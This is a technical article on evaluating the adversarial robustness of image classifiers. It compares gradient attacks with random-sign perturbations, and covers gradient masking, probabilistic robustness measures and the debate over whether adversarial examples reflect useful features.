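| PGD, L2 limit of 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| PGD, L-infinity limit of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |

The L2 attack failed in a comparison where reinforcement learning seemed to give a large advantage under the L2 limit and almost none under the L-infinity limit. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes no value by more than 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, so an attack with an L2 limit of 2.0 could have used any perturbation that the L-infinity attack found. The L2 attack left accuracy at 69.05%, while the L-infinity attack reduced it to 15.76%, so the L2 attack missed an available perturbation on more than half of the images.

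Zou and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and found almost no difference between the ordinary network and the one trained with reinforcement learning. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial perturbations harder to find with gradients but doesn't remove them. During the L2 attack, consecutive gradients pointed in similar directions in the ordinary network (a cosine of about 0.8) but partly opposed each other in the reinforcement learning network (about −0.2), so each step partly undid the previous one.

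Their list of attacks doesn't include random noise. A random sign perturbation with an L2 norm of 7.0 would move every value by about 0.126, or 32 brightness levels. Noise that strong might have caused more errors than the L2 attack did, which would have exposed the failure with little computation.

#### What to run next

Carlini and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a test for masking. Some of these attacks estimate the gradient from small changes in the model's scores. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the predicted label, which makes them slower but harder for a defence to block by accident. However, gradient-free attacks often fail against randomised models.

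Attacks computed on another model don't use the defended model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest computing them on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same network without the defence. Attacking that undefended network directly is also useful, because if the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the attack or in some other part of the model. They also suggest building a deliberately weak model to confirm that a new attack can break it.

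No result of this comparison proves that a network is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their developers had already tested with attacks designed for them, as described in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A mathematical proof can show that no perturbation within a given limit changes the network's answer, but usually only for particular images and for networks designed to make the proof possible.

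### Random signs lower accuracy more than the attack does

An attack limited to a given ε could choose any random sign perturbation of that size, so a perfect attack would succeed on every image that random signs can make the model misclassify. If random signs succeed on an image where the attack failed, the attack missed a perturbation within its limit.

A randomised model can make an error by chance, whatever the perturbation, and a mistake in units or clipping can make the random perturbation larger than the attack's. Both possibilities are worth ruling out before interpreting the result.

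Athalye and colleagues suggest a brute-force version of this test, with 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, with the same norm as the attack, and checking that these succeed less often than white-box attacks. They say this test suits only a minority of evaluations, and they warn against following their checklist mechanically.

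They also describe a random search that looks for the smallest successful change. It begins with points far from the image and, after each success, searches only at smaller distances. They suggest running it on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random samples.

The comparison should be made image by image, because an attack can break far more images than random signs do and still miss some that random signs break. If an attack breaks 900 of 1,000 images, and random signs break 290, including five of the 100 that the attack missed, the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 9.5%, not the 10% measured with the attack alone. Those five images are also a good place to look for the fault in the attack.

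#### Label leaking

An attack can even make images easier to classify. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM images scored 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8/255 but only 76.6% on clean images. They called this effect label leaking because the network can use FGSM's pattern to identify the correct label.

A random sign perturbation contains no information about the label, so it should not raise accuracy above the clean level as FGSM does here. If accuracy under random signs stayed near 76.6%, FGSM would look less harmful than noise. Kurakin and colleagues consider an attack defective if it raises accuracy above the clean level.

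"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends testing with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label, such as one that computes the gradient with the model's predicted label or one that targets the least likely class. A network trained and tested with the second attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, so it was no longer more accurate under attack than on clean images.

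Testing only images the model already classifies correctly, as in the procedure above, can hide label leaking, because clean accuracy is then 100% and the attack cannot raise it. The predicted label is also the correct one for those images, so switching from one to the other changes nothing. For the network trained on FGSM, the attack must have corrected the predictions for at least 12.1% of all test images, more than half of those the network had originally misclassified. An extra run on the full test set would reveal these corrections.

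#### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, used random signs to get around masked gradients. Their attack, R+FGSM, first takes a random sign step of size α and then spends the rest of ε on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(N)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′L(θ, x′, y))

The test used a version that aims for the least likely class, on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. The error rates in the table include images that the networks already got wrong.

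| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, and a single gradient step seemed to do little harm. Adding the random step raised its error rate to 64.8%.

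It is surprising that the random step helps, because it uses up half of ε. Each pixel value moves by the full ε if the random and gradient signs agree, and returns to where it started if they disagree. Only about half of the values change, so on a linear classifier the attack would lower the score difference by only half as much as FGSM on average. The random step could help only because the gradient at the clean image was a poor predictor of the loss further away.

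Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to adversarial training with one-step attacks. A network can reduce its training loss either by becoming robust or by making the loss curve sharply near each image, so that a single gradient step produces a weak perturbation. The gradients had not vanished, since their average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained Inception v3 and 0.10 in the standard one. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused more errors in the adversarially trained network (36.3%) than one-step perturbations computed on the network itself (26.6%).

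For this network, a random first step worked better than a gradient first step, with an error rate of 64.8% compared with 58.3%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's local gradients are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. The random first step did not work better on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2. These figures don't show the error rate under random signs alone, because the second step still follows the gradient.

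#### Repairing the attack

If random signs beat an attack, the first things to check are what share of the gradients are zero and whether the loss rises as the attack proceeds. The margin can replace cross-entropy as the loss, and a smaller step size may help if the loss jumps around. Random starting points can move the attack away from a misleading gradient, although Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients can return after the first step.

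Beating random signs is only a minimum requirement for the repaired attack. Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM. The network scored over 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

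## Does passing a random test show that a model is robust?

Passing a random test does not show that a model is robust to attack. The test estimates how often a random perturbation causes an error, but a model is robust only if no perturbation within the limit causes one. A CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² possible sign patterns at a given ε. If only one of them caused an error, random draws would practically never find it, but an attacker using the gradient might.

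*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists three forms of the worst-case question: whether any perturbation within the limit causes an error, how large the limit can be before one does, and which perturbation raises the loss most. The probabilistic question is what share of perturbations, drawn from a stated distribution, leave the answer correct, which researchers call the model's probabilistic robustness.

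Accuracy on a random test sets an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, but no lower limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy under noise that stays within the same limit. If even one allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify an image, that image counts as wrong in the worst case, though the model may classify it correctly under nearly every random draw. Average accuracy of 60% under random signs therefore means that worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, apart from sampling error, while an average of 99% is compatible with any worst-case accuracy from 0% to 99%.

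*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on 229 trained models. The table shows three versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns use uniform noise and cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The AutoAttack column, which uses a standard combination of strong attacks, covers all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
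|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

At 0.03, the second and third networks differ by half a percentage point under noise but by 46 points under attack. A tester who saw only these noise results would have little reason to suspect that one of the networks had no robustness.

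### More draws barely help

Taking more draws seems an obvious way to make the test stricter. The flat-boundary example shows how little this achieves. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one random sign perturbation moves the image at least a distance t towards the boundary is at most exp(−t² / (2ε²)). Among K draws, the expected number that get this far is at most

K · exp(−t² / (2ε²))

This falls to one when

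t = ε√(2 ln K)

so the best of K draws is unlikely to go much further. The next table gives this distance for ε = 8/255 and compares it with the 1.39 that FGSM covers on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Number of draws, K | Approximate reach of the best draw | Share of FGSM's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.095 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.135 | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.165 | 12% |
| 1 billion | 0.202 | 15% |

Doubling the distance means raising K to the fourth power, from 100 draws to 100 million, for example.

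For an image 0.16 from the boundary, a million random draws at ε = 8/255 have roughly an 85% chance of causing no errors, but FGSM would flip the image's label with an ε of less than 1/255.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates much smaller probabilities by adapting multi-level splitting, a method for rare events. The method starts with ordinary random perturbations, keeps those that bring the model closest to an error, and generates new ones at least as close. Repeating this breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of the perturbations pass each of seven stages, the estimated probability of an error is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

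This method uses the model's scores to choose which perturbations to keep, so it is closer to a gradient-free attack than to a random control that ignores those scores. Any error it finds proves that the model is vulnerable, but when it finds none, the result is only a statistical estimate, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge.

### Classifiers that look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied how a classifier can be accurate, withstand large random perturbations and still fail under tiny chosen ones. Their first theorem concerns an image at distance r from a flat boundary. If a random perturbation comes uniformly from a ball of radius R, with R at least r, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

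½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

When R is ten times r, this is about one in ten million for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, and less than one in 10³²⁸ for a 224 × 224 colour image.

The theorem assumes a perturbation of fixed L2 length R, but a random sign perturbation with fixed ε has length ε√d. Substituting this for R makes the bound approach ½ exp(−r² / (2ε²)) as d increases. As before, this limit does not depend on the size of the image.

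#### Two overlapping balls

The theorem assumes that the image is close to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues built a model with two classes to show how this could be true of nearly all images. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the balls' centres are 2c apart, and the classifier's boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if c is small, but in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Almost every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about c away from it.

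Take c = 0.1, 3,072 dimensions and points spread evenly through each ball. Their theorems then imply that

- the classifier is right on at least 99.99999% of points,
- a perturbation of length 0.2 can change the label of at least 99.99999% of them, and
- a random perturbation drawn from a ball of radius 1 causes an error at most 2.1% of the time.

Random tests do work in a second model, which replaces the balls with two half-balls that meet along their flat faces, leaving no space between the classes. As the dimension grows, the points crowd towards the boundary at about the same rate as the effect of a random perturbation shrinks, so the chance of an error doesn't fall to zero. Any fixed space between the classes would make it fall to zero. Keeping the data away from the boundary is normally desirable, but here it also prevents a random test from detecting the weakness.

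#### Experiments with longer random perturbations

Sutton and colleagues then tested real networks. They moved each correctly classified image along its loss gradient, trying 256 lengths, and recorded the shortest one that changed the label. For each image on which this attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with L2 lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. An image counted as a failure if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

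The table gives their test-set results. For the first three datasets, each network separated only two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Images the attack could fool | Of these, failed at 2 times the attack's length | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
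| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4% |

When the random perturbations were no longer than the adversarial perturbations, at most 0.26% of test images failed for any pair of CIFAR-10 classes. A tester using random perturbations of that size would have concluded that these networks were almost perfectly stable.

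The results at 10 times the attack's length don't match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, its bound allows at most 0.02% of images to fail in 2,000 draws, but 40.6% did. One likely reason is that the attack followed a single gradient direction, so the true distance to the boundary could be shorter than the attack's length. Curved boundaries may also contribute. Some perturbations were also very large. For one picture of a cat, the random changes had a root mean square of about 0.35 per value, and the result wasn't clipped to the valid range before the network classified it. The experiments show that random perturbations usually need to be several times longer than an attack to cause a failure, but not that real failure rates shrink as fast as the theorem predicts.

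### What errors under noise reveal

Ford and colleagues argue that when noise does cause errors, adversarial errors are nearby. Their argument and Sutton and colleagues' both follow from the same flat boundary, although the conclusions sound like opposites.

If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors on an image at a rate μ, the formula introduced earlier puts a flat boundary at a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means the boundary is 0.23 away, less than a twentieth of the length of typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image.

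A random test is informative when it finds errors, but finding none is only weak evidence of robustness. After 1,000 clean draws, the 3/n rule puts the error rate on that image below about 0.3%, which the formula converts to a distance of at least 0.27. A million clean draws would raise that lower bound only to 0.45. FGSM at ε = 8/255 reaches 1.39, so most of the attack's range remains untested.

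Stronger noise helps more than extra draws, because the distance grows in proportion to σ. But ruling out a boundary within a distance of 1.39 using 1,000 draws would take noise with σ of about 0.5. Even at half that strength, a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues had trained on the same noise misclassified 37.8% of test images. They also applied the distance formula to ImageNet, where changes shorter than 5.0 are almost invisible. Even with σ = 0.6, the nearest error would be more than 5.0 away only if the error rate were below 10⁻¹⁵, which no practical number of draws could confirm.

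The formula can also give reason to suspect that an attack has missed a shorter perturbation. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, random perturbations of length 3.92 changed the label of an aeroplane picture in 4 of 2,000 draws. These figures correspond to σ = 0.071 and μ = 0.2%, so a flat boundary would be about 0.20 away. Their attack needed a perturbation of length 0.39. Either the attack missed a shorter one or the boundary curves, and a stronger attack could help determine which.

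Average accuracy can hide how many images are sometimes misclassified. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.1, and about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% under that noise. By the formula, each of those images would have a misclassified point within a distance of about 0.31.

#### A check on defences

A noise test can cast doubt on a defence even when gradient masking makes attacks fail. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. If a defence had moved a roughly flat decision boundary further from the images, it should have reduced errors under noise.

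This check can also give the wrong answer. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resisted small L-infinity perturbations but did worse than an ordinary network under noise. With noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When the noise affected a random 20% of pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%, respectively.

The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes. But noise that pushes a pixel across the threshold may turn it fully from black to white. The flat-boundary formula doesn't apply to such a network, so poor results under noise don't prove that it is vulnerable within its L-infinity limit.

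### When no attacker is expected

For some systems, the probability of failure is more useful to know than whether any of the 2³⁰⁷² sign patterns is harmful. A medical scanner or a factory camera may have to cope with sensor noise and poor lighting but not with an attacker who computes gradients. If a camera classifies a million frames a day and noise causes an error on one frame in a million, it makes about one such error a day, and engineers can decide whether the rest of the system can tolerate that.

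Zhao connects this measurement to safety engineering, where standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable failure rates. Depending on the system, the relevant rate might be failures per hour, as for flight control software, or failures per demand, as for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, so a model's failure rate is only one input to assessing it.

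Researchers have defined this probability in several ways. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) considers random pairs of nearby inputs and bounds the chance that a network's outputs for them differ too much. *RoMA* (2021) counts a random perturbation as a failure only if the network's confidence in the wrong label reaches a threshold. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues aim for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, because they consider worst-case training too conservative. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes its measure as a complement to adversarial risk, "not a replacement".

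The choice between the two measures can change which model looks best. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness too, a gain they describe as "for free". But their scores leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise, and adversarially trained networks misclassify more of these. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under noise roughly estimates accuracy on all noisy images. At a noise level of 0.03, this is 92.6% for the ordinary ResNet-18, 93.3% for the noise-trained one and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so with no attacker and only mild noise, the ordinary network would be a better choice than the adversarially trained one. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does best, with 79.5%, compared with 66.4% for the noise-trained one and 44.6% for the ordinary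 one.

The two goals can also conflict during training. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train on adversarial examples but give less weight to those with the highest loss, to keep the model from fitting extreme cases in a way that worsens its overall failure rate.

#### Which noise?

A probability of failure is meaningful only for a stated distribution of perturbations, and Wang and colleagues point out that testers rarely know the right one. They therefore search a family of distributions for the one under which the model fails most often. The result depends on how broad that family is. If it includes distributions that always produce one particular perturbation for each image, the search can choose the worst perturbation for each, and the measure becomes worst-case accuracy again.

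Flipping a coin independently for each pixel poorly models most real disturbances. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested networks on images of colorectal tissue under six more realistic changes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus blur and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 had higher clean accuracy, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was only slightly higher, at 40.74%. A test with random signs would not have measured robustness to either kind of blur.

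Tests against small adversarial perturbations can miss such weaknesses too. An ordinary network scored 85.7% under the most severe contrast change in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, while an adversarially trained one scored 55.3%.

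## Does a large gap show that a model relies on adversarial directions?

A large gap shows that a model's output changes far more when an input moves in the attack's direction than when it moves equally far in a random one. It is tempting to conclude that the model "relies on" the attack's direction, but that phrase can mean three different things:

- The model is sensitive along the direction, so a small step changes its output a lot.
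- The model uses the direction, so its predictions on ordinary images depend on where they lie along it.
- The direction carries information, so an image's position along it helps to predict the correct label.

A large gap is evidence only that the model is sensitive to adversarial directions. A linear classifier of handwritten digits can be sensitive to changes along a direction that it doesn't use and that carries no information. Suppose that 400 pixels near the edges are black (value 0) in every image. Training changes each weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the weights on these pixels keep their random starting values, unless the training method shrinks all weights. Say half are +0.05 and half are −0.05. These weights add nothing to the score of an ordinary image.

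At ε = 0.1, an attacker can brighten the 200 pixels with negative weights and lower the score difference by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. After clipping, random signs on the same 400 pixels change the score difference by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an image has a score difference of 0.5, this attack would change its label, but random signs practically never would.

### Networks that have learned nothing

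Networks with random weights also have small adversarial perturbations, although they have not been trained on any data and so cannot have learned to use its features. This is the strongest reason not to infer from a gap that a model uses adversarial directions or that those directions carry information.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this for convolutional networks with random Gaussian weights, a standard starting point for training, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Each network outputs one number, whose sign is the predicted class. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 95% over the choice of weights. The step's L2 length stays below a constant as the number of input values, N, grows. If most of those values are not close to zero, the input's L2 length is about √N,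 so the perturbation is smaller than the input by a factor of order √N.

The proof assumes that

- the number of layers is fixed,
- the number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next,
- every layer, including the input, has enough channels relative to the logarithm of the number of positions, and
- the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

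*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had already covered ReLU networks of any fixed depth and networks of any depth with odd activation functions (σ(−x) = −σ(x)). For an input with d channels at each position, the perturbation's length is at most of order 1/√d times the input's, with an extra logarithmic factor for ReLU. The proof shows that such a perturbation exists but gives no way to find it. Both papers' guarantees are for inputs with many channels. A colour photograph has only three, so the guarantees describe idealised networks better than actual image classifiers.

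Daniely and Mehalel's proof suggests how random signs would affect these networks, though neither paper proves this effect. They show that the gradient changes little over the distance the attack travels, and changes even less as the number of positions grows, so the network is nearly linear around the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) gives the same explanation for fully connected networks. As with a linear classifier, random signs with the same L2 length as the gradient step would typically shift the output by only 1/√N as much, or about 1/55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. They would flip the prediction only if the output was already close to zero.

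A small gradient step provably flips an untrained network's prediction, and we can infer that random sign perturbations of equal length rarely do. An untrained network should therefore show a large gap, though we would have to measure it by changed predictions instead of errors, because the network's accuracy is no better than chance.

*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) covers both chosen and random changes for a simpler kind of network, a very wide, fully connected one with random weights that sorts strings of n bits into two classes. It proves that for ReLU networks, the nearest string in the other class is on average about √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away, which closely matches its simulations. It also proves that the number of random flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, and in simulations this number was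 about n/3. For n = 3,072, it takes about 8 well-chosen flips or about 1,000 random ones. Each flip reverses a whole bit, so these are large changes to some inputs rather than small changes to all of them.

A network that has learned nothing can also have a large gap, so the gap alone can't show what a trained network has learned. Gaps in trained networks may have a different cause.

### Do adversarial directions carry information?

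Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this directly with a relabelling experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the network predicts the target class.
4. Relabel the image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

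To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary images with the wrong labels. One version used random targets, and the other based each target on the true class, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
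| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that learned from the visible objects in that training set would call clean dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The network reached 43.7% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%, so it learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also applies to clean images.

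Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful, non-robust features. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, and write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image can push that average below zero.

Later experiments have reproduced the result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with random targets on five medical datasets, with ε = 4/255. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the new network's accuracy was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

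#### Visible features can leak in

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) identified a weakness in the random-target version. An attack towards "cat" may slightly strengthen visible features of cats. Because random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, the new network could learn from even a faint signal of this kind.

Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten features that he could prove were robust. After training on the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so visible features explain some of the random-target result. After training on the fixed-target set, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. He found no evidence that robust features had leaked into the fixed-target set, and he considered the fixed-target result more reliable. Leakage is also a concern for the PathMNIST result.

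#### Some adversarial directions are artefacts

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that carry no useful information. His attack pushes one CIFAR-10 network towards the target class while holding ten other networks, trained from different random starts, to the correct class. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment. These are his results at ε = 8/255:

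| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The two attacks succeed almost equally often, so a tester would measure nearly the same gap with either. But a new network learned something about clean images from only one of the two sets of perturbations.

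Nakkiran also made a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand any perturbation up to ε = 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 memorised 10,000 of these images, including the wrong labels, an adversarial perturbation of ε = 0.01 could flip its answer on almost every test image. The images already contain random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, so random sign perturbations of 0.01 would probably have had little effect. The gap would then be large even though no fragile direction in the data carries information.

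In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and say they never meant to claim otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit useful features. They add that standard networks don't become vulnerable on Nakkiran's dataset unless there is label noise or overfitting.

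#### What counts as a feature?

Another of Goh's replies, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), identifies a flaw in the formal definition of these features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part carries no information. The fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as the whole explanation. If all useful, non-robust features were mixtures of this kind, the attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

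Some training methods may also be unable to use the information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested these features in self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Non-robust features were hardly usable, while robust ones worked nearly as well as natural images. The paper concludes that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one type of training than real features.

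Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. An attacker can make small changes to many overlapping features, and the interference adds up in the feature that matters. On this account, the attack's direction need not itself be a feature. The relabelling experiment would still work, because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features.

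In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. The evidence from real networks is less direct, because superposition in a ResNet-18 couldn't be controlled and was measured only by how well another model could reconstruct the network's internal values.

### How often do attacks exploit artefacts?

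Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary PGD finds artefacts of the kind Nakkiran built. They trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts and measured how far a successful attack moved the copies' average prediction. A score of 1 means the attack moved this average as much as it typically differs between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

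| Network | ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

For the ordinary network, accuracy under attack falls by only three points between 3/255 and 8/255, so the gap can barely change unless random signs start to cause errors. Over the same range, the share of bugs falls from about two in five to almost none. The size of the gap is therefore a poor indicator of which kind of weakness the attack found.

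The score assumes that attacks which transfer between copies exploit features of the data. Attacks might also transfer because copies with the same architecture share artefacts, but a relabelling test supports the assumption. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on attacks designed not to transfer, the networks reached a clean accuracy of only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones.

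### Do models use these directions on ordinary images?

A direction can carry information that a particular model ignores, so showing that the model uses it takes separate evidence. The fixed-target experiment provides some of this evidence, because the new network learned the fragile patterns even though visible features also predicted its training labels. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* examined trained networks directly, by tracking their class scores as images moved along particular directions. It found that the networks were most vulnerable along the same directions they used to classify images.

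Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, so a drop in clean accuracy afterwards is indirect evidence that the network had relied on them. In the medical study by Mouton and colleagues, accuracy on PathMNIST was 88.55% after ordinary training and 76.08% after adversarial training. But adversarial training also changes a network in many other ways, so the loss of fragile features may not explain the whole drop.

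In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that networks use adversarial directions on unmodified ImageNet images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Only the ordinary network was right on 10% of images, and a filter that removed fine detail lowered its accuracy on these from 100% to 23.7%. Only the adversarially trained network was right on another 4.3%, and a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy on these from 0% to 31.8%. With the milder filter, the ordinary network still classified 85.1% of the images that both networks had originally got right.

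This suggests that the ordinary network uses fine detail, which sometimes helps and sometimes misleads it. The way the researchers chose the groups exaggerates the effect, though. Accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise, and images on which two networks disagree are often borderline, so any small change could flip a prediction. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the second group, but about as many others joined it, as one would expect if many were borderline. Fine detail also includes much more than the directions an attack follows.

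### Can the gap rank models?

A smaller gap doesn't reliably indicate a better or less fragile model. Comparing gaps requires results under both noise and attack, and many rankings don't report both. *VanillaBench* (2026) says that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, but lists no score for random noise. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) is better suited to this comparison because it reports clean accuracy, average accuracy over 100 random draws per image, and accuracy under PGD.

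The next table uses the *PRBench* results from Zhang and colleagues to roughly calculate the gap for the three CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier. The gap is estimated accuracy on all noisy images minus accuracy under attack. The calculation assumes that AutoAttack had the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The two ordinary-style networks scored 0% at that limit, so they must also score 0% at 0.12. For the adversarially trained network at 0.12, the table uses the 1.4% that Crawford and colleagues measured on a similar network at 32/255, or about 0.125.

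| Training | Estimated gap at about 0.03 | Estimated gap at about 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 points | 45 points |
| With uniform noise | 93 points | 66 points |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 37 points | About 78 points |

At 0.03, the adversarially trained network has by far the smallest gap because it withstands many attacks. Its gap is the largest at 0.12, where attacks break all three networks and it is the most robust to noise. The noise was uniform, so random signs would give somewhat different numbers, but the order of the networks could reverse in the same way.

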